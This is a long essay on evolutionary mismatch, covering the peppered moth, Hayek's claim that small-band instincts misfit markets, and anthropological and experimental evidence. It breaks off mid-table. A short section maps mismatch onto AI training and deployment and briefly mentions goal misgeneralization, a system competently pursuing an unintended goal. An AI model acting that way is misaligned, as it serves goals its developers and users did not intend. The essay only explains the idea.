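# Mismatch between the environment that shaped a disposition and the one it acts in: Hayek's argument and its AI counterpart

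## Dispositions, the environments that shape them, and what mismatch means

Animals, people and trained machines all have tendencies that formed under one set of conditions and now operate under another. When such a tendency stops working because the conditions differ, biologists call it evolutionary mismatch. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly argued that human instincts, formed in small bands, are poorly suited to a market society of strangers. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study systems that do well in training but go wrong in use. The same few terms apply in all three fields, and the peppered moth is a convenient example for defining them.

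The peppered moth, *Biston betularia*, rests by day on tree trunks and branches, where birds hunt it by sight. Most British peppered moths were once pale with black speckles and hard to see against lichen. During the Industrial Revolution, smoke killed the lichen and soot blackened the bark, and a dark form of the moth became common. After the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s, the lichen came back and the dark form dwindled.

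A disposition is a standing tendency to respond to certain situations in certain ways, whether inherited, learned or trained. The peppered moth's habit of resting on bark through the day is a disposition. Its colour is a trait, a wider term for almost anything measurable about an organism. According to Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, pale and dark moths rest in the same places and seldom fly by day. Their colour determines whether this behaviour hides or exposes them.

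Under selection, inherited variants become more common in conditions where they leave more offspring. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell found that birds took more pale moths in polluted woods and more dark ones in clean woods, but critics objected that such experiments crowded the moths together and put them in unnatural places. The geneticist Michael Majerus designed a larger test to meet these objections, and Cook and colleagues published it after his death. Over six years he released 4,864 moths in a garden near Cambridge, at most twelve a night, each inside a netting sleeve around a randomly chosen branch. He removed the sleeves before dawn and counted a moth as eaten if it was missing four hours after sunrise. He saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths. A dark moth's chance of surviving the day was about 91 per cent of a pale moth's. This modest handicap compounds over the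 several days a wild moth lives. In traps nearby, the dark form fell from 12 per cent of the catch in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007.

Majerus worked among clean trees, so his figures are direct evidence about the dark moth's decline but only indirect evidence about its rise. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, compared museum specimens with both lichen and bare bark. They used a model of bird vision in which a score near 1 means that a bird could not tell moth from background. In lightness, pale moths scored 1.8 against lichen and 8.6 against bare bark, while dark moths scored 6.6 and 3.1. In colour, dark moths matched bare bark no better than pale ones. Walton and Stevens also pinned paper moths with pastry bodies to lichen-covered trunks. The pale ones had a 0.64 chance of lasting 48 hours and the dark ones 0.43.

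A disposition's shaping environment is the conditions under which selection or training favoured it, and its acting environment is the conditions in which it now operates. For a pale moth near a Victorian factory town, the shaping environment was lichen-covered woodland and the acting environment was black bark. For a dark moth after the Clean Air Acts, it was roughly the reverse. In both cases, the same behaviour could have a different result in the new environment.

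Some dispositions adjust to their surroundings. Peppered moth caterpillars change colour and choose resting places to match their background, and Eacock, Rowland and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive colour change and background choice behaviour in peppered moth caterpillars*, found that they do so even with their eyes covered. A flexible disposition copes with more environments than a fixed one, but past environments shaped it too, and they limit which changes it can adjust to.

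### A trait, an old environment and a new one

The standard scheme comes from *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial whose main text dates from 2012. It circulated for years as a white paper, so some of the criticism predates its publication. The scheme has three elements: a trait T, the environment E1 in which T evolved, and a different environment E2. A mismatch exists when T does harm in E2 that it did not do in E1.

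T need not have been useful in E1. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals. Fearlessness may have freed them for other activities, or mutations that reduced fear may have accumulated because no predators killed the birds that carried them. Either way, fearlessness is disastrous once people bring in rats or cats.

In the tutorial's best-documented example, aquatic insects lay their eggs on solar panels. Gábor Horváth's team suspected that the insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. They measured the light coming off panels and off water, then let several species choose. The panels were a stronger stimulus than water, and the insects preferred them and laid eggs on them. When the team added white, non-polarising borders, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive. Here T is attraction to polarised reflections, E1 is the surface of ponds, and E2 is the panels.

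Few cases are this clear-cut, and Lloyd and colleagues list what a well-supported one needs. A researcher must name the population and the trait, give some evidence that the trait is inherited, show that it existed in E1, show that it is associated with harm in E2, and identify the mechanism that produces the harm. Anyone who claims that T was an adaptation, and not merely neutral, must also give evidence that it raised fitness in E1 and explain how. (Fitness here means an organism's propensity to leave offspring in a given environment.) The more of these requirements a hypothesis meets, the better confirmed it is, though there is no single threshold at which it becomes established.

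Researchers can study every item in the insect case, because ponds still exist and insects can be tested in choice experiments. Human cases are harder. Hardened arteries may have been almost unknown before agriculture, so the disease itself cannot be T. The researcher has to find the older traits that produce it on a modern diet, and then decide which period counts as E1. That period is hard to settle because some of the genes behind human appetite are old enough to occur in nematode worms, while other features of digestion may be a few thousand years old. Flexible traits are a further complication. Skin that tans is adapted to gradual seasonal changes in sunlight, and it burns when someone goes straight into strong sun after months indoors, which their ancestors seldom did.

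Dispositions in this scheme can also be inherited culturally, through teaching and imitation. Lloyd and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Putnam's study of Italy, which gave powers to its provinces in the 1970s. Northern provinces, where trade guilds had long encouraged cooperation among equals, built efficient governments. Southern provinces, where people had long competed for the favour of superiors, did much worse. Putnam did not call this mismatch, but if the term fits, cultural norms can suit a new environment as badly as any instinct.

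### Mismatch without harm

The tutorial's definition excludes traits that are harmless or even beneficial in a new environment. A rival definition in the philosophy of biology allows them. It defines mismatch in terms of a trait's selected effects, the effects that explain why selection kept the trait. A mismatch is any departure from the old environment that stops a trait from producing its selected effects or makes it worse at producing them. For example, mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats. In a house without cats, those mechanisms never help the mice escape, so the mice are mismatched by this definition even though they are better off without cats.

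The definition yields four types of mismatch, according to where the chain from trait to effect breaks:

- **The trait fails to develop.** Human hands have grasping as a selected effect, and a child exposed to thalidomide in the womb may be born without usable hands.
- **The trait develops but has no effect.** The pale moth's wings grow normally and fail to conceal it on sooty bark.
- **The organism misreads its environment.** Certain marine bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, which there means downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface. In the southern hemisphere the same pull would take them up into it.
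- **The organism reads its environment correctly and responds wrongly.** Konrad Lorenz described what happens when a cat is shut in a room with a long succession of mice that cannot escape. It eats several, kills a few more without eating them, then catches mice and lets them go, and finally only stalks. In the wild most hunts fail, so the urge to stalk has to outlast the urge to kill. The cat never mistakes what a mouse is.

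The last two types need different fixes. Horváth's white borders worked because the insects were misreading a cue, so changing the cue was enough. The cat was not misreading a cue, so changing how the mice appeared to it would not have helped.

Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, reject the definition and side with Lloyd and colleagues. They argue that the point of the concept in medicine is to explain that an organism does badly because its environment has changed by more than it could adapt to. The mouse has adapted, since it is less fearful where there is less to fear. Its species has always lived among a mix of houses with and without cats, so the house without a cat is part of E1. They also imagine an animal that lives on a single unfamiliar food that happens to be a perfect diet. None of its mechanisms for balancing nutrients is working as it should,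 so the animal is severely mismatched under the rival definition, and they do not see how that classification would be useful to biomedical research.

The reply about the mouse seems right, at least as a point about mice. The diet case is less damaging. A doctor can ignore the well-fed animal, but the verdict is still right that its health now depends on the food and no longer on its appetite. If the food changes, the appetite may not keep it healthy. Anyone who wants to know whether a disposition is reliable has reason to care about that even while the animal is healthy.

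### Three standards of failure

A good part of this quarrel is about which yardstick to use. Bourrat and Griffiths give a general form that makes the choice explicit. An organism with trait P is mismatched to E2, relative to E1 and by some measure f, when

f(P, E1) > f(P, E2).

The formula is incomplete until someone specifies both the reference environment and the measure. *Stranger in a strange land* (Morris 2018) proposes using the best possible environment for the organism as the reference, instead of the ancestral one. Bourrat and Griffiths object that almost everything alive would then be mismatched, including rainforests on the nitrogen-poor soils they evolved with, and that "mismatch" would become another name for poor adaptation and no longer explain it.

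There are three candidate measures of mismatch: fitness, welfare, and whether the trait still produces its selected effects. These can easily give different results. Morris (2019), in *Be fruitful and multiply*, points out that short sight is a health defect but may not reduce the number of offspring people have where opticians sell glasses, and that breast cancer late in life can be devastating yet hardly affect fitness. He also imagines a childless woman of thirty, an only child of only children, who has had her tubes tied. Her fitness is close to zero and will stay there, however much her health improves or declines.

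Lloyd and colleagues accept harm to either fitness or welfare, and they want to include late-life disease because it is worth curing. Morris answers that a loss of health with no loss of fitness is not clearly an evolutionary matter, since selection acts on fitness. He would keep mismatch as a rule of thumb for finding treatments, but not as the explanation of the disease. By the selected-effects standard, the short-sighted eye has failed, even though its owner, with glasses on, may have lost neither fitness nor welfare.

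Calling a disposition a misfit is incomplete without saying what standard it fails to meet. Instincts shaped in small bands might fail to do in a market what they did in a band, even as the people who have them grow richer and more numerous. The selected-effects sense of mismatch, in which a disposition no longer does what it was selected for, prejudges least here because it leaves open whether that failure is bad.

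### Training, deployment and distribution shift

For an AI model, the shaping environment is the set of cases it is trained on, and the acting environment is deployment, when it is used on real cases after training. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model in many small steps so that its outputs score better on examples or practice tasks. It works roughly like selection in moths, in that tendencies that raise the score grow stronger, although selection sorts among many organisms and training changes a single system.

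In this setting, a distribution describes how often each kind of situation comes up. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training and the one in use, and it covers two distinct changes. In what follows, x is a situation and y is the right response to it.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes. Different situations occur, or the same ones occur in different proportions, but the right response to each stays the same. A spam filter trained on office mail and then installed in a hospital faces this problem. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same situation now calls for a different response. If a phrase that used to mark fraudulent messages becomes a bank's ordinary wording, the filter will wrongly keep blocking messages that contain it.

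Biologists make much the same distinction. Li, van Vugt and Colarelli (2018) write in *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis* that many inputs to human psychological mechanisms have changed in quantity and intensity, or no longer have the same associations with fitness. Bourrat and Griffiths give an example of a broken association. Infants form their tastes from the flavours in milk, so a baby raised on formula who avoids flavours that were not in the milk will avoid vegetables.

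The kind of shift can depend on who describes the situation. To an entomologist, solar panels are a new situation, and the right response to water hasn't changed. But if the situation is described as the insect senses it, as a broad surface giving off polarised light, then it is an old situation in which the right response has reversed. The same ambiguity arises whenever a model's inputs leave out the feature an engineer would use to tell two cases apart. A system can also remain competent after a shift, as in goal misgeneralization, where it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one.

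A disposition can fail even when its environment hasn't changed. Water fleas grow armour when they detect chemical traces of predators, and occasionally an armoured flea ends up in a pool without predators, having used resources for defence that could have gone into offspring. Bourrat and Griffiths stress that even the best possible rule makes such mistakes at a predictable rate in the environment that shaped it, because the cues were never perfect. If a model gets one case in a hundred wrong both in deployment and on new cases of the kind it was trained on, its error rate alone is not evidence of mismatch.

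## Hayek's argument that small-band instincts misfit the market order

Friedrich Hayek thought people have two sets of moral habits, formed at different times and suited to groups of different sizes. He traced the older set to small hunting bands in which everyone knew everyone. The newer set consists of learned rules, such as respect for property and contract, that allow strangers to trade. He argued that the older habits still govern much of people's sense of fairness and do damage when people act on them across a whole economy. He called the demand for a just distribution of incomes an atavism, meaning the return of an ancestral trait.

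### Three texts and a disputed editor

Hayek made the argument three times. The first was a 1976 lecture in Australia, "The Atavism of Social Justice", which appears in the Centre for Independent Studies' *Social Justice, Socialism and Democracy*. The second was "The Three Sources of Human Values", a lecture at the London School of Economics in May 1978, which he published in 1979 as the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. The longest version is the opening chapter of his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), which traces the development from hunting bands to world trade.

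The book is also the weakest evidence of what Hayek himself thought. His biographer Alan Ebenstein reports in *The Fatal Deceit* (2005) that Hayek fell ill in about August 1985 and did no more work on it. Ebenstein used papers that Hayek's secretary had given to an archive at Stanford. Over the next two and a half years, the book's editor, the philosopher W. W. Bartley, reorganised chapters, rewrote paragraphs and inserted passages by other people. Bartley's research assistant later found his own suggestions printed word for word. The secretary recalled Hayek saying that he hardly recognised the result, but Hayek also told people that Bartley had improved it, and he agreed to publication.

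The economist James Buchanan wrote that the central ideas were already in the early drafts, which he had seen (*Hayek and the Forces of History*, 1988–89). Caldwell doubts that anyone will ever separate Hayek's share from Bartley's, but finds a good deal of continuity with the 1978 lecture (*The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, 2000). The mismatch argument is fairly clearly Hayek's own, because he had already made nearly all of it in the two lectures.

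### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

1. Human instincts formed over a very long time in bands of a few dozen people.
2. These instincts coordinated a band through aims that all its members could see and through loyalty to fellows they knew.
3. The extended order, Hayek's name for large-scale cooperation among strangers, works through prices and abstract rules instead.
4. Genetic change is too slow to have fitted the instincts to the extended order.
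5. People who act on these instincts at the scale of the extended order damage it.

Hayek put the size of a band at "50 or so" in the 1976 lecture and at fifteen to forty in 1978. He supposed that humans had lived in such groups for at least a hundred times as long as they have farmed and built towns. The philosopher Gerald Gaus later challenged this picture with newer anthropology. In Hayek's account, members hunted prey they could all see, and anyone who left the group soon died. Hayek also saw drawbacks in this life. A member could do little that the others disapproved of, and the band could respond only to events that its members noticed. Members felt solidarity only with each other, so the extended order had to curb hostility to outsiders as well as generosity to insiders.

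The two lectures differ slightly on how a band divided its food. In 1976 Hayek said that members received shares according to their importance to the band's survival. In 1978 he accepted another writer's view that early humans shared roughly in proportion to need. An instinct to reward importance would lead people to support different policies today than an instinct to meet need would.

To show how trade changed things, Hayek imagined Neolithic traders carrying boatloads of flint axes from Britain across the Channel to exchange for amber and probably wine. Their search for the best price led them to strangers who gained more from the axes than the traders' neighbours would have. Hayek was conjecturing about their motives, as he often did in his history of morals, but the economics behind the example is more solid. Knowledge of what people need and how to supply it is scattered among millions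 of people. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without having to know why or agree on a common aim.

Hayek argued in 1978 that genes had had little time to change, since people had lived in bands for about 50,000 generations and outside them for only 500, or 100 for most people's ancestors. The 1988 book adds that some peoples joined the extended order only a few centuries ago and seem as able to learn its rules as anyone else. If so, people must acquire the rules by teaching and imitation. The general claim that ten thousand years is too short for genetic change is less certain, because some features of human digestion may be that recent. Hayek needs only the narrower claim that these instincts haven't changed much.

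Even if the first four premises are true, they don't establish the fifth. They show that selection did not fit the instincts to a market economy, but the instincts could still happen to work there, so Hayek needs economics to show that they cause harm.

### Social justice as an instinct

In the 1976 lecture, Hayek said that he had spent more than ten years trying to find out what "social justice" means and had concluded that, in a society of free people, it means nothing. He argued that almost everyone believes in it because people have inherited feelings from bands whose members really did share out the catch by a common view of merit. In his account, these feelings lead people today to look at market incomes and feel that somebody has shared them out badly.

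Hayek's argument makes three separate claims. The conceptual claim is that nobody distributes incomes in a market, so the resulting pattern can be neither just nor unjust. The evolutionary claim is that the demand for a just pattern comes from instincts formed in small hunting bands. The economic claim is that when governments change prices and incomes to meet this demand, people lose the information that would have led them to the work where they are most useful. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the demand could come from the hunting band and still be meaningful.

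The conceptual claim is the weakest. Legislatures choose tax and property rules and can foresee roughly who will do badly under them, even though nobody decides what a particular plumber earns. Hayek also came close to offering his own standard of justice. He wrote that if people call pay just when it does as much as possible for the chances of a community member picked at random, they should regard market pay as just. Someone who accepts that standard can ask whether a given tax raises or lowers those chances, and some taxes might raise them.

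### Two moralities and two sorts of world

Hayek sometimes called the band's instincts "natural morality", but he preferred to reserve "morality" for the learned rules, which cover property, honesty, contract, trade, competition and privacy. Most are prohibitions that mark out an area where each person may decide for himself. Hayek thought that the rules spread because groups that followed them grew, and that most people who obeyed them neither understood nor liked them.

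Hayek bluntly explained that people dislike the market's rules because, as moral rules come to cover more people, everyone owes less to each. A person can deal honestly with far more people than they can share supper with, so the duty to share has to lapse outside the family. In the 1976 lecture he went further and said that a businessman who employs a less efficient person out of sympathy fails in a duty to the public. In 1978 he wrote that the market's customs involve withholding what needy neighbours we know might need, in order to serve thousands of people we don't know. He expected most readers to find this repellent, and he took that reaction as a sign of the small-band instinct.

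The problem is the fit between the instincts and their setting, not the instincts themselves. In *The Fatal Conceit* Hayek said that people must learn to live in "two sorts of world at once". If they applied the rules of the family or the band to the whole economy, they would destroy it, and if they applied market rules inside their families and other close groups, they would crush those. For example, a father would be making the second mistake if he auctioned food to his children.

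The sentence about crushing close groups comes from the disputed book. In the closest passage in the 1976 lecture, Hayek remarks that the same rules should govern a person's dealings with everyone "except for natural ties" to family. The idea is at least consistent with what Hayek wrote before Bartley was involved.

Most of life goes on in groups that are neither a family nor a world market, such as a firm of 200 people, a village or a national health service. Hayek gave no test for deciding which set of rules these middle-sized groups should follow, though much of the political argument is about them. He did accept that solidarity helps voluntary groups inside the extended order to work together, and that common ends can unite a whole society during a temporary emergency that endangers everyone.

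### A bad harvest, in a band and among strangers

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the same response can work in one setting and fail in the other.

A band of 40 people usually eats 400 sacks of grain in a season, or 10 each. This year it harvests 300. Everyone starts with an equal share of 7.5 sacks, and then they adjust. They can see that a nursing mother needs more and that a man with a good fishing spot can manage on less. They also know who is fit enough to gather roots, including anyone who pretends not to be. If they gather food equivalent to another 40 sacks, the average rises to 8.5. Most of the food goes where people need it.

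Now suppose the family holding the grain doubles the price of a sack. Nobody learns anything from this, because they all watched the crop fail. An injured hunter whose goods would once have bought 10 sacks now gets 5. The others may lose his help next year, and they won't soon forgive the family.

A region of a million strangers has the same shortage in proportion. Its people usually eat 10 million sacks of grain a year, but this year they harvest 7.5 million. The government holds the price at the usual 10 coins and gives everyone the right to buy 7.5 sacks. No official can see who needs more. A brewer buys his full ration, though he could have made cider instead. A merchant with spare grain three valleys away would lose money hauling it in to sell at 10 coins a sack, so he leaves it where it is.

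If the price is free to rise, buyers and merchants both have a reason to act differently. Suppose that for each extra coin, buyers use 150,000 fewer sacks and merchants bring in 100,000. Each extra coin then narrows the gap of 2.5 million sacks by 250,000, so the price settles 10 coins higher, at 20. At that price, buyers use 1.5 million fewer sacks than usual, and merchants bring in a million.

| | Band, equal shares then adjustment | Strangers, old price and ration | Strangers, higher price |
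|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (sacks) | 300 | 7.5 million | 7.5 million |
| Extra food found (sacks) | 40 | 0 | 1 million |
| Average per person (sacks) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

The price has done for a million strangers what looking around did for 40 neighbours, but some people fare much worse than the average. A person with 100 coins to spend on grain could buy 10 sacks in a normal year and can now buy only 5, which is less than the ration. If 100,000 people are in this position, a payment of just under 60 coins each would bring them back to 7.5 sacks, even if their extra buying raised the price by about a coin a sack. The payments would cost about 3 per cent of what the region spends on grain. Hayek's 1976 lecture leaves room for such a payment, since it allows for "a decent minimum" provided outside the market. So the example is a much stronger argument against freezing the price than against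 helping the people whom the higher price hurts.

The result also depends on whether there is grain to bring in. If there is none, the price has to rise by nearly 17 coins, the average stays at 7.5 sacks, and the person with 100 coins gets 3.75. Equal rations then look much better, and Hayek's exception for common emergencies might apply.

Under the four-part scheme in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016), a crowd that demands the old price and equal shares shows mainly a misresponse. Its members see correctly that food is short, but their response no longer gets it to those who need it. They also misread the situation to some extent, because they don't see the needs of strangers, and a merchant who asks 20 coins looks to them like the family that took advantage of its neighbours.

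If people were only misreading the merchant, an explanation of what prices do might calm them, but if the response itself is wrong, they could understand the explanation and still be angry. Hayek's views moved toward the second possibility. According to an essay on Econlib, he had long hoped that better economic education would win people over, but late in life he concluded that the trouble began before education.

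### What the origin of a feeling can show

Even if Hayek is right about where the demand for equal shares comes from, its origin doesn't show that it is unjustified. Parents' care for their children is at least as old as the hunting band, but nobody thinks its age makes it wrong, and Hayek wanted families to keep it. Rejecting a moral view because of how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy.

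Hayek denied committing the fallacy in *The Fatal Conceit*, but his denial concerned the opposite inference, that whatever survives selection is good. He was less careful about treating what is primitive as bad. When he called the demand for just distribution "strictly an atavism", he wrote as though its primitive origin went a long way towards refuting it.

The origin of a moral feeling can still be evidence of how reliable it is. If people would feel outraged by a price rise whether or not it did any harm, their outrage is a poor guide to whether it did. The mismatch argument therefore weakens a bare appeal to moral feeling. It does not rebut reasons given for equal shares, which have to be judged on their merits. The same caution applies to feelings that Hayek shared. In 1976 he complained about free riders who claim a share of what others produce, and resentment of free riders would have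 been as useful in a band as generosity was.

In the introduction to *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek conceded that if central direction could produce at least as much as the market does, how to do so justly would be a grave moral problem. On that account, the evolutionary story explains why people keep wanting socialism, while the case against it rests on economics, which is a better basis for the argument.

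### Cohen's camping trip

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), gave reasons for sharing that don't depend on its origins. He described a camping trip among friends who wouldn't charge one another for using a football or for fish they happened to catch. He then imagined a trip run on market principles. In the part retold in Jacobin's *G. A. Cohen Showed Why We Should All Be Socialists* (2022), a camper named Sylvia finds an apple tree. She tells the others they may have apples if they give her less work, more room in the tent or more bacon at breakfast.

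Cohen expected most people to prefer the first trip, and he attributed this to two principles, equality and community. He objects on grounds of community even to inequalities that he doesn't consider unjust. In a passage quoted by Mises Daily, he says that two people can't enjoy full community if one makes and keeps ten times as much as the other, because the poorer one faces difficulties that the richer one could help with but doesn't.

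Hayek could accept nearly all of this as a description of camping, because he thought that band rules suited bands, and a few friends with a shared aim and a full view of the fish are much like a band. The dispute is about whether a whole society should try to live this way. Cohen thought that this would be desirable and that the main obstacle was "our lack of a suitable organisational technology", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Why Not Socialism?*, rather than selfishness. Crooked Timber's *Why Not Socialism? by G.A. Cohen* (2009) summarises him as saying that this lack doesn't make the search for one futile or the principles of existing societies any more attractive.

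This is a good challenge to a mismatch argument, because a mismatch alone doesn't show that the disposition, rather than the environment, should change. White borders on solar panels solved the egg-laying problem without changing the insects, and Cohen wanted people to look for institutions that would do something similar for generosity.

Hayek replies that dispersed knowledge is the obstacle. Campers can see the apples and the tent, but no planner can see the brewer's cider press or the merchant's grain three valleys away. In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek says there is "no known way" except a competitive market to show people where their efforts will add most to the total. Read literally, this is close to Cohen's own position, since Cohen also thought that nobody yet knew how to do it. Elsewhere in the same introduction, Hayek makes the much stronger claim that socialist aims are factually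 and even logically impossible, which the present lack of a design can't prove.

Joshi, in *Why Not Socialism*, defends something near the stronger claim with a dilemma. If a society owns its productive assets collectively, the information problem makes Cohen's ideal incoherent, not just hard to reach. If it allows private ownership, ideally motivated people would share without compulsory taxes, and Cohen can no longer say how his socialism differs from capitalism. The second half seems to me too easy if people are generous but not ideally so, because taxes might still be needed. The first half depends on whether prices require private owners who keep the gains.

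To get round that, Cohen considered a proposal by the political theorist Joseph Carens to keep market prices but tax incomes until they are equal. People would follow the prices because they wanted to serve others. The merchant would still see grain selling at 20 coins and haul it in, but he wouldn't keep the profit. Hayek would probably answer with a point he borrowed from a nineteenth-century economist, that only a person with an interest in knowing the details of a business will learn them. That may well be true, but it is a claim about motives. The argument from dispersed knowledge shows why a society needs something like prices, but not how much people must gain from responding to them.

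Life on the camping trip may also be less desirable at scale. A contribution to the 2011 *Symposium (Dossier) on G. A. Cohen* in the magazine *Mondoperaio* argues that Cohen overlooked problems of desirability as well as feasibility. Hayek's remarks on the band suggest one problem of desirability. Friends on a trip chose one another and go home after a week, whereas a member of a band was permanently watched by people whose approval he needed. If nobody could leave, some of what Cohen valued in community might feel like supervision.

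Most existing economies fall between Cohen's ideal and a market without redistribution. Their governments leave most prices alone and tax incomes to pay for pensions, schools and relief. Hayek objected in 1976 that redistribution takes money people would have invested and weakens the rewards that draw them to useful work, but he did not estimate the size of these losses. Two economists could accept everything he said about bands and prices and still have good reason to vote differently if one found that a particular tax costs 1 per cent of output and the other found that it costs 20 per cent.

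## Evidence on whether human instincts are as Hayek described them

Researchers have tested two of Hayek's premises, one about the size of ancestral bands and the other about the instincts that formed in them. The evidence is indirect and comes from censuses of living foragers, the remains of old settlements, and experiments in which people divide money with strangers.

### Who lives with whom in foraging bands

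Hayek was roughly right about the size of bands, which he put at "50 or so" in his 1976 lecture. In *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011) analysed records of 5,067 people in 32 present-day foraging societies. They found that the average person lived in a band of about 28 adults, which is not far from Hayek's figure once children are counted.

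Most members of a band were not genetic relatives. Among other primates, one sex usually leaves the group at puberty, but in these societies either sex might leave or stay, and adult brothers and sisters often lived together. According to a university press release, *Anthropologists link human uniqueness to hunter-gatherer group structure* (2011), bands also included several people unrelated to the rest by blood or marriage. Hill and colleagues infer that the benefits of helping relatives can't explain how much band members cooperate. Hayek could accept this, because he wrote about loyalty to known fellows, not only to kin.

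Hayek's picture of a band that nobody could leave and survive has held up less well. The Ache of Paraguay, who lived by foraging until the 1970s, visited and moved between bands so often that a band kept the same members for months but not for years. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues asked 32 Ache and 75 Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, about their past dealings with randomly chosen adults of the same sex, covering 1,201 pairs. In about 90 per cent of the Ache pairs, the two people had talked, camped together and shared meat at least once over an average of 11 years. For the Hadza, the figures were 30 to 40 per cent over seven years. Hill and colleagues estimate that a man in either society sees more than 300 other men making tools during his life, whereas a male chimpanzee interacts with about 20 other males.

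The Ache were recalling events from at least 40 years earlier, but previous checks had found that they remembered quite accurately who lived with whom. If the estimates are roughly right, Hayek's band was one camp in a network of several hundred people, most of them acquaintances. When the researchers showed Hadza people a photograph of someone of their own sex, 72 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women could name the person. Instincts formed in such a network might cope with hundreds of familiar people and still be poorly suited to trade with people whom nobody in the network will ever meet.

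### Whether ancient societies were like these

Living foragers are a useful guide to the past only if ancient foragers lived in similar ways. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, a study of foragers in the Philippines, gives some reason to think they did. Agta camps resemble those of the Ache, the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa in size, residence and relatedness, although they live on different continents. But according to the study, farmers may have taken the better land and left today's foragers with places where crops won't grow.

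Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, take this doubt much further, arguing that between about 129,000 and 11,500 years ago, some people lived in small, mobile, fairly equal bands, while others lived in large, settled or unequal societies. Even among recent mobile foragers, camp sizes varied widely. Nine Ju/'hoansi camps recorded in 1964 had between 9 and 117 residents. In central Africa, Mbuti camps averaged 36 people among archers and 150 among net hunters.

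Groups could grow much larger where food was dense and reliable, especially along coasts and rivers. Some forager villages had more than 1,000 people. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly on fish and other aquatic food, and when the Spanish described them in the 1500s, a hereditary ruler governed 50 to 60 villages.

Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions, but most of these cases are too recent to show what kind of groups human instincts evolved in. Only five begin before the end of the Pleistocene. Singh and Glowacki mark two of the five as having large groups, one in Europe and one in the Middle East, both within the last 30,000 years. They mark none of their eight African cases this way. For earlier Africa they rely on 27 sites where people gathered shellfish or used other dense, reliable foods. These sites show that people had the kind of food that supports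 large groups, but not that large groups lived there. Singh and Glowacki point out that few archaeologists have worked in Africa and that the sea has risen 120 metres since the last glacial peak, covering much of the old coast. This could explain why evidence of large groups is missing, but it doesn't show that they existed.

Large settlements could have shaped human instincts even if they were rare. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of land. In 499 of them, people live as sparsely as the Ju/'hoansi, at 10 to 16 per 100 square kilometres. The last has 2,500 per 100 square kilometres, like the densest foraging settlements in New Guinea. That one patch would hold between a quarter and a third of the population, so life there might have considerably affected which instincts were selected, but only if such places lasted for many generations and their people left descendants. Nobody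 knows whether they did.

Their psychological evidence is also suggestive. People in experiments favour strangers who share a trivial label with them, such as a shirt colour. This habit would be of little use to someone who cooperated only with a few dozen familiar people, but it could help in a village of a thousand. A network like that of the Ache might also explain the habit, so it isn't strong evidence for ancient villages.

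### Instincts that could support a market

Gerald Gaus accepted that human morality formed in small, egalitarian bands, but in *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021) he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Hayek's. He thought that humans evolved to reciprocate, follow rules and resist domination as well as to share. As the political scientist Nick Cowen summarizes the argument in a review of the book, a powerful male rules the group through fear among most other apes, whereas human bands made even their strongest members obey common rules. Gaus argued that these habits helped create the market order, since strangers can trade more easily if they expect each other to keep to rules and if no strongman can seize what they earn.

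Gaus's account also undermines the idea that shared aims held a band together. Hunters who agree on which animal to chase can still disagree about how to divide the meat. Cowen describes the members of small-scale societies as having overlapping but never identical interests. They had to establish who had broken a rule, agree that it was wrong, and punish offenders in steps that let them return to the group. People in a large society also need these skills for living with conflict.

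But Gaus relied on egalitarian bands as heavily as Hayek did. If Singh and Glowacki are right that some ancestors lived under chiefs, selection may also have favoured people who were good at dominating others or at deferring to those who did. Gaus partly allowed for this, since he thought people inherit both egalitarian feelings and a desire to dominate, and that human nature is too complicated to match any modern ideology. Cowen adds that a new fossil or a reinterpreted artefact could change the history the argument depends on.

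Larry Arnhart, who defends classical liberalism on Darwinian grounds, objects to Hayek's claim that freedom requires people to repress their instincts. In *Hayek's Freudianism and the Prehistory of Liberty* (2011), a post on his blog Darwinian Conservatism, he asks why people resist slavery if the desire for freedom is recent. He also argues that trade is much older than farming, so people may have an inherited taste for it. Hayek allowed in *The Fatal Conceit* that early bands might have traded with groups they met while following game.

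In another post, *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* (2013), Arnhart takes up the economist Viktor Vanberg's distinction between human desires that small groups satisfy and those that markets satisfy better. People may accept the frustrations of a market because it gives them more of other things they want, and they can still find close company in families and voluntary groups.

This is a good reply to the idea that markets only frustrate human nature, but it doesn't remove Hayek's problem. People can want what a market supplies without being disposed to follow its rules. After a storm, they may be glad that a shop has bottled water and still want to punish the shopkeeper for raising the price. The argument from ancient trade is more damaging to Hayek's case, because exchange involves rules as well as goods. But an instinct for trading with familiar partners might not extend to strangers.

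### How people divide money with strangers

Experiments can test directly how people behave towards strangers. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran three games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ranging from Hadza foragers, who bought none of their food, to people in Accra and rural Missouri, who bought all of it. In each game, one player divided a sum equal to a day's local wage with an anonymous partner, and the pair played only once.

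| Game | What can happen after the offer | Average offer, lowest to highest population | Predicted rise in offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Nothing | 26–47% | 23 points |
| Ultimatum | The partner can refuse, leaving both with nothing | 25–51% | 20 points |
| Third-party punishment | An onlooker can pay to have the divider fined | 20–43% | 11 points |

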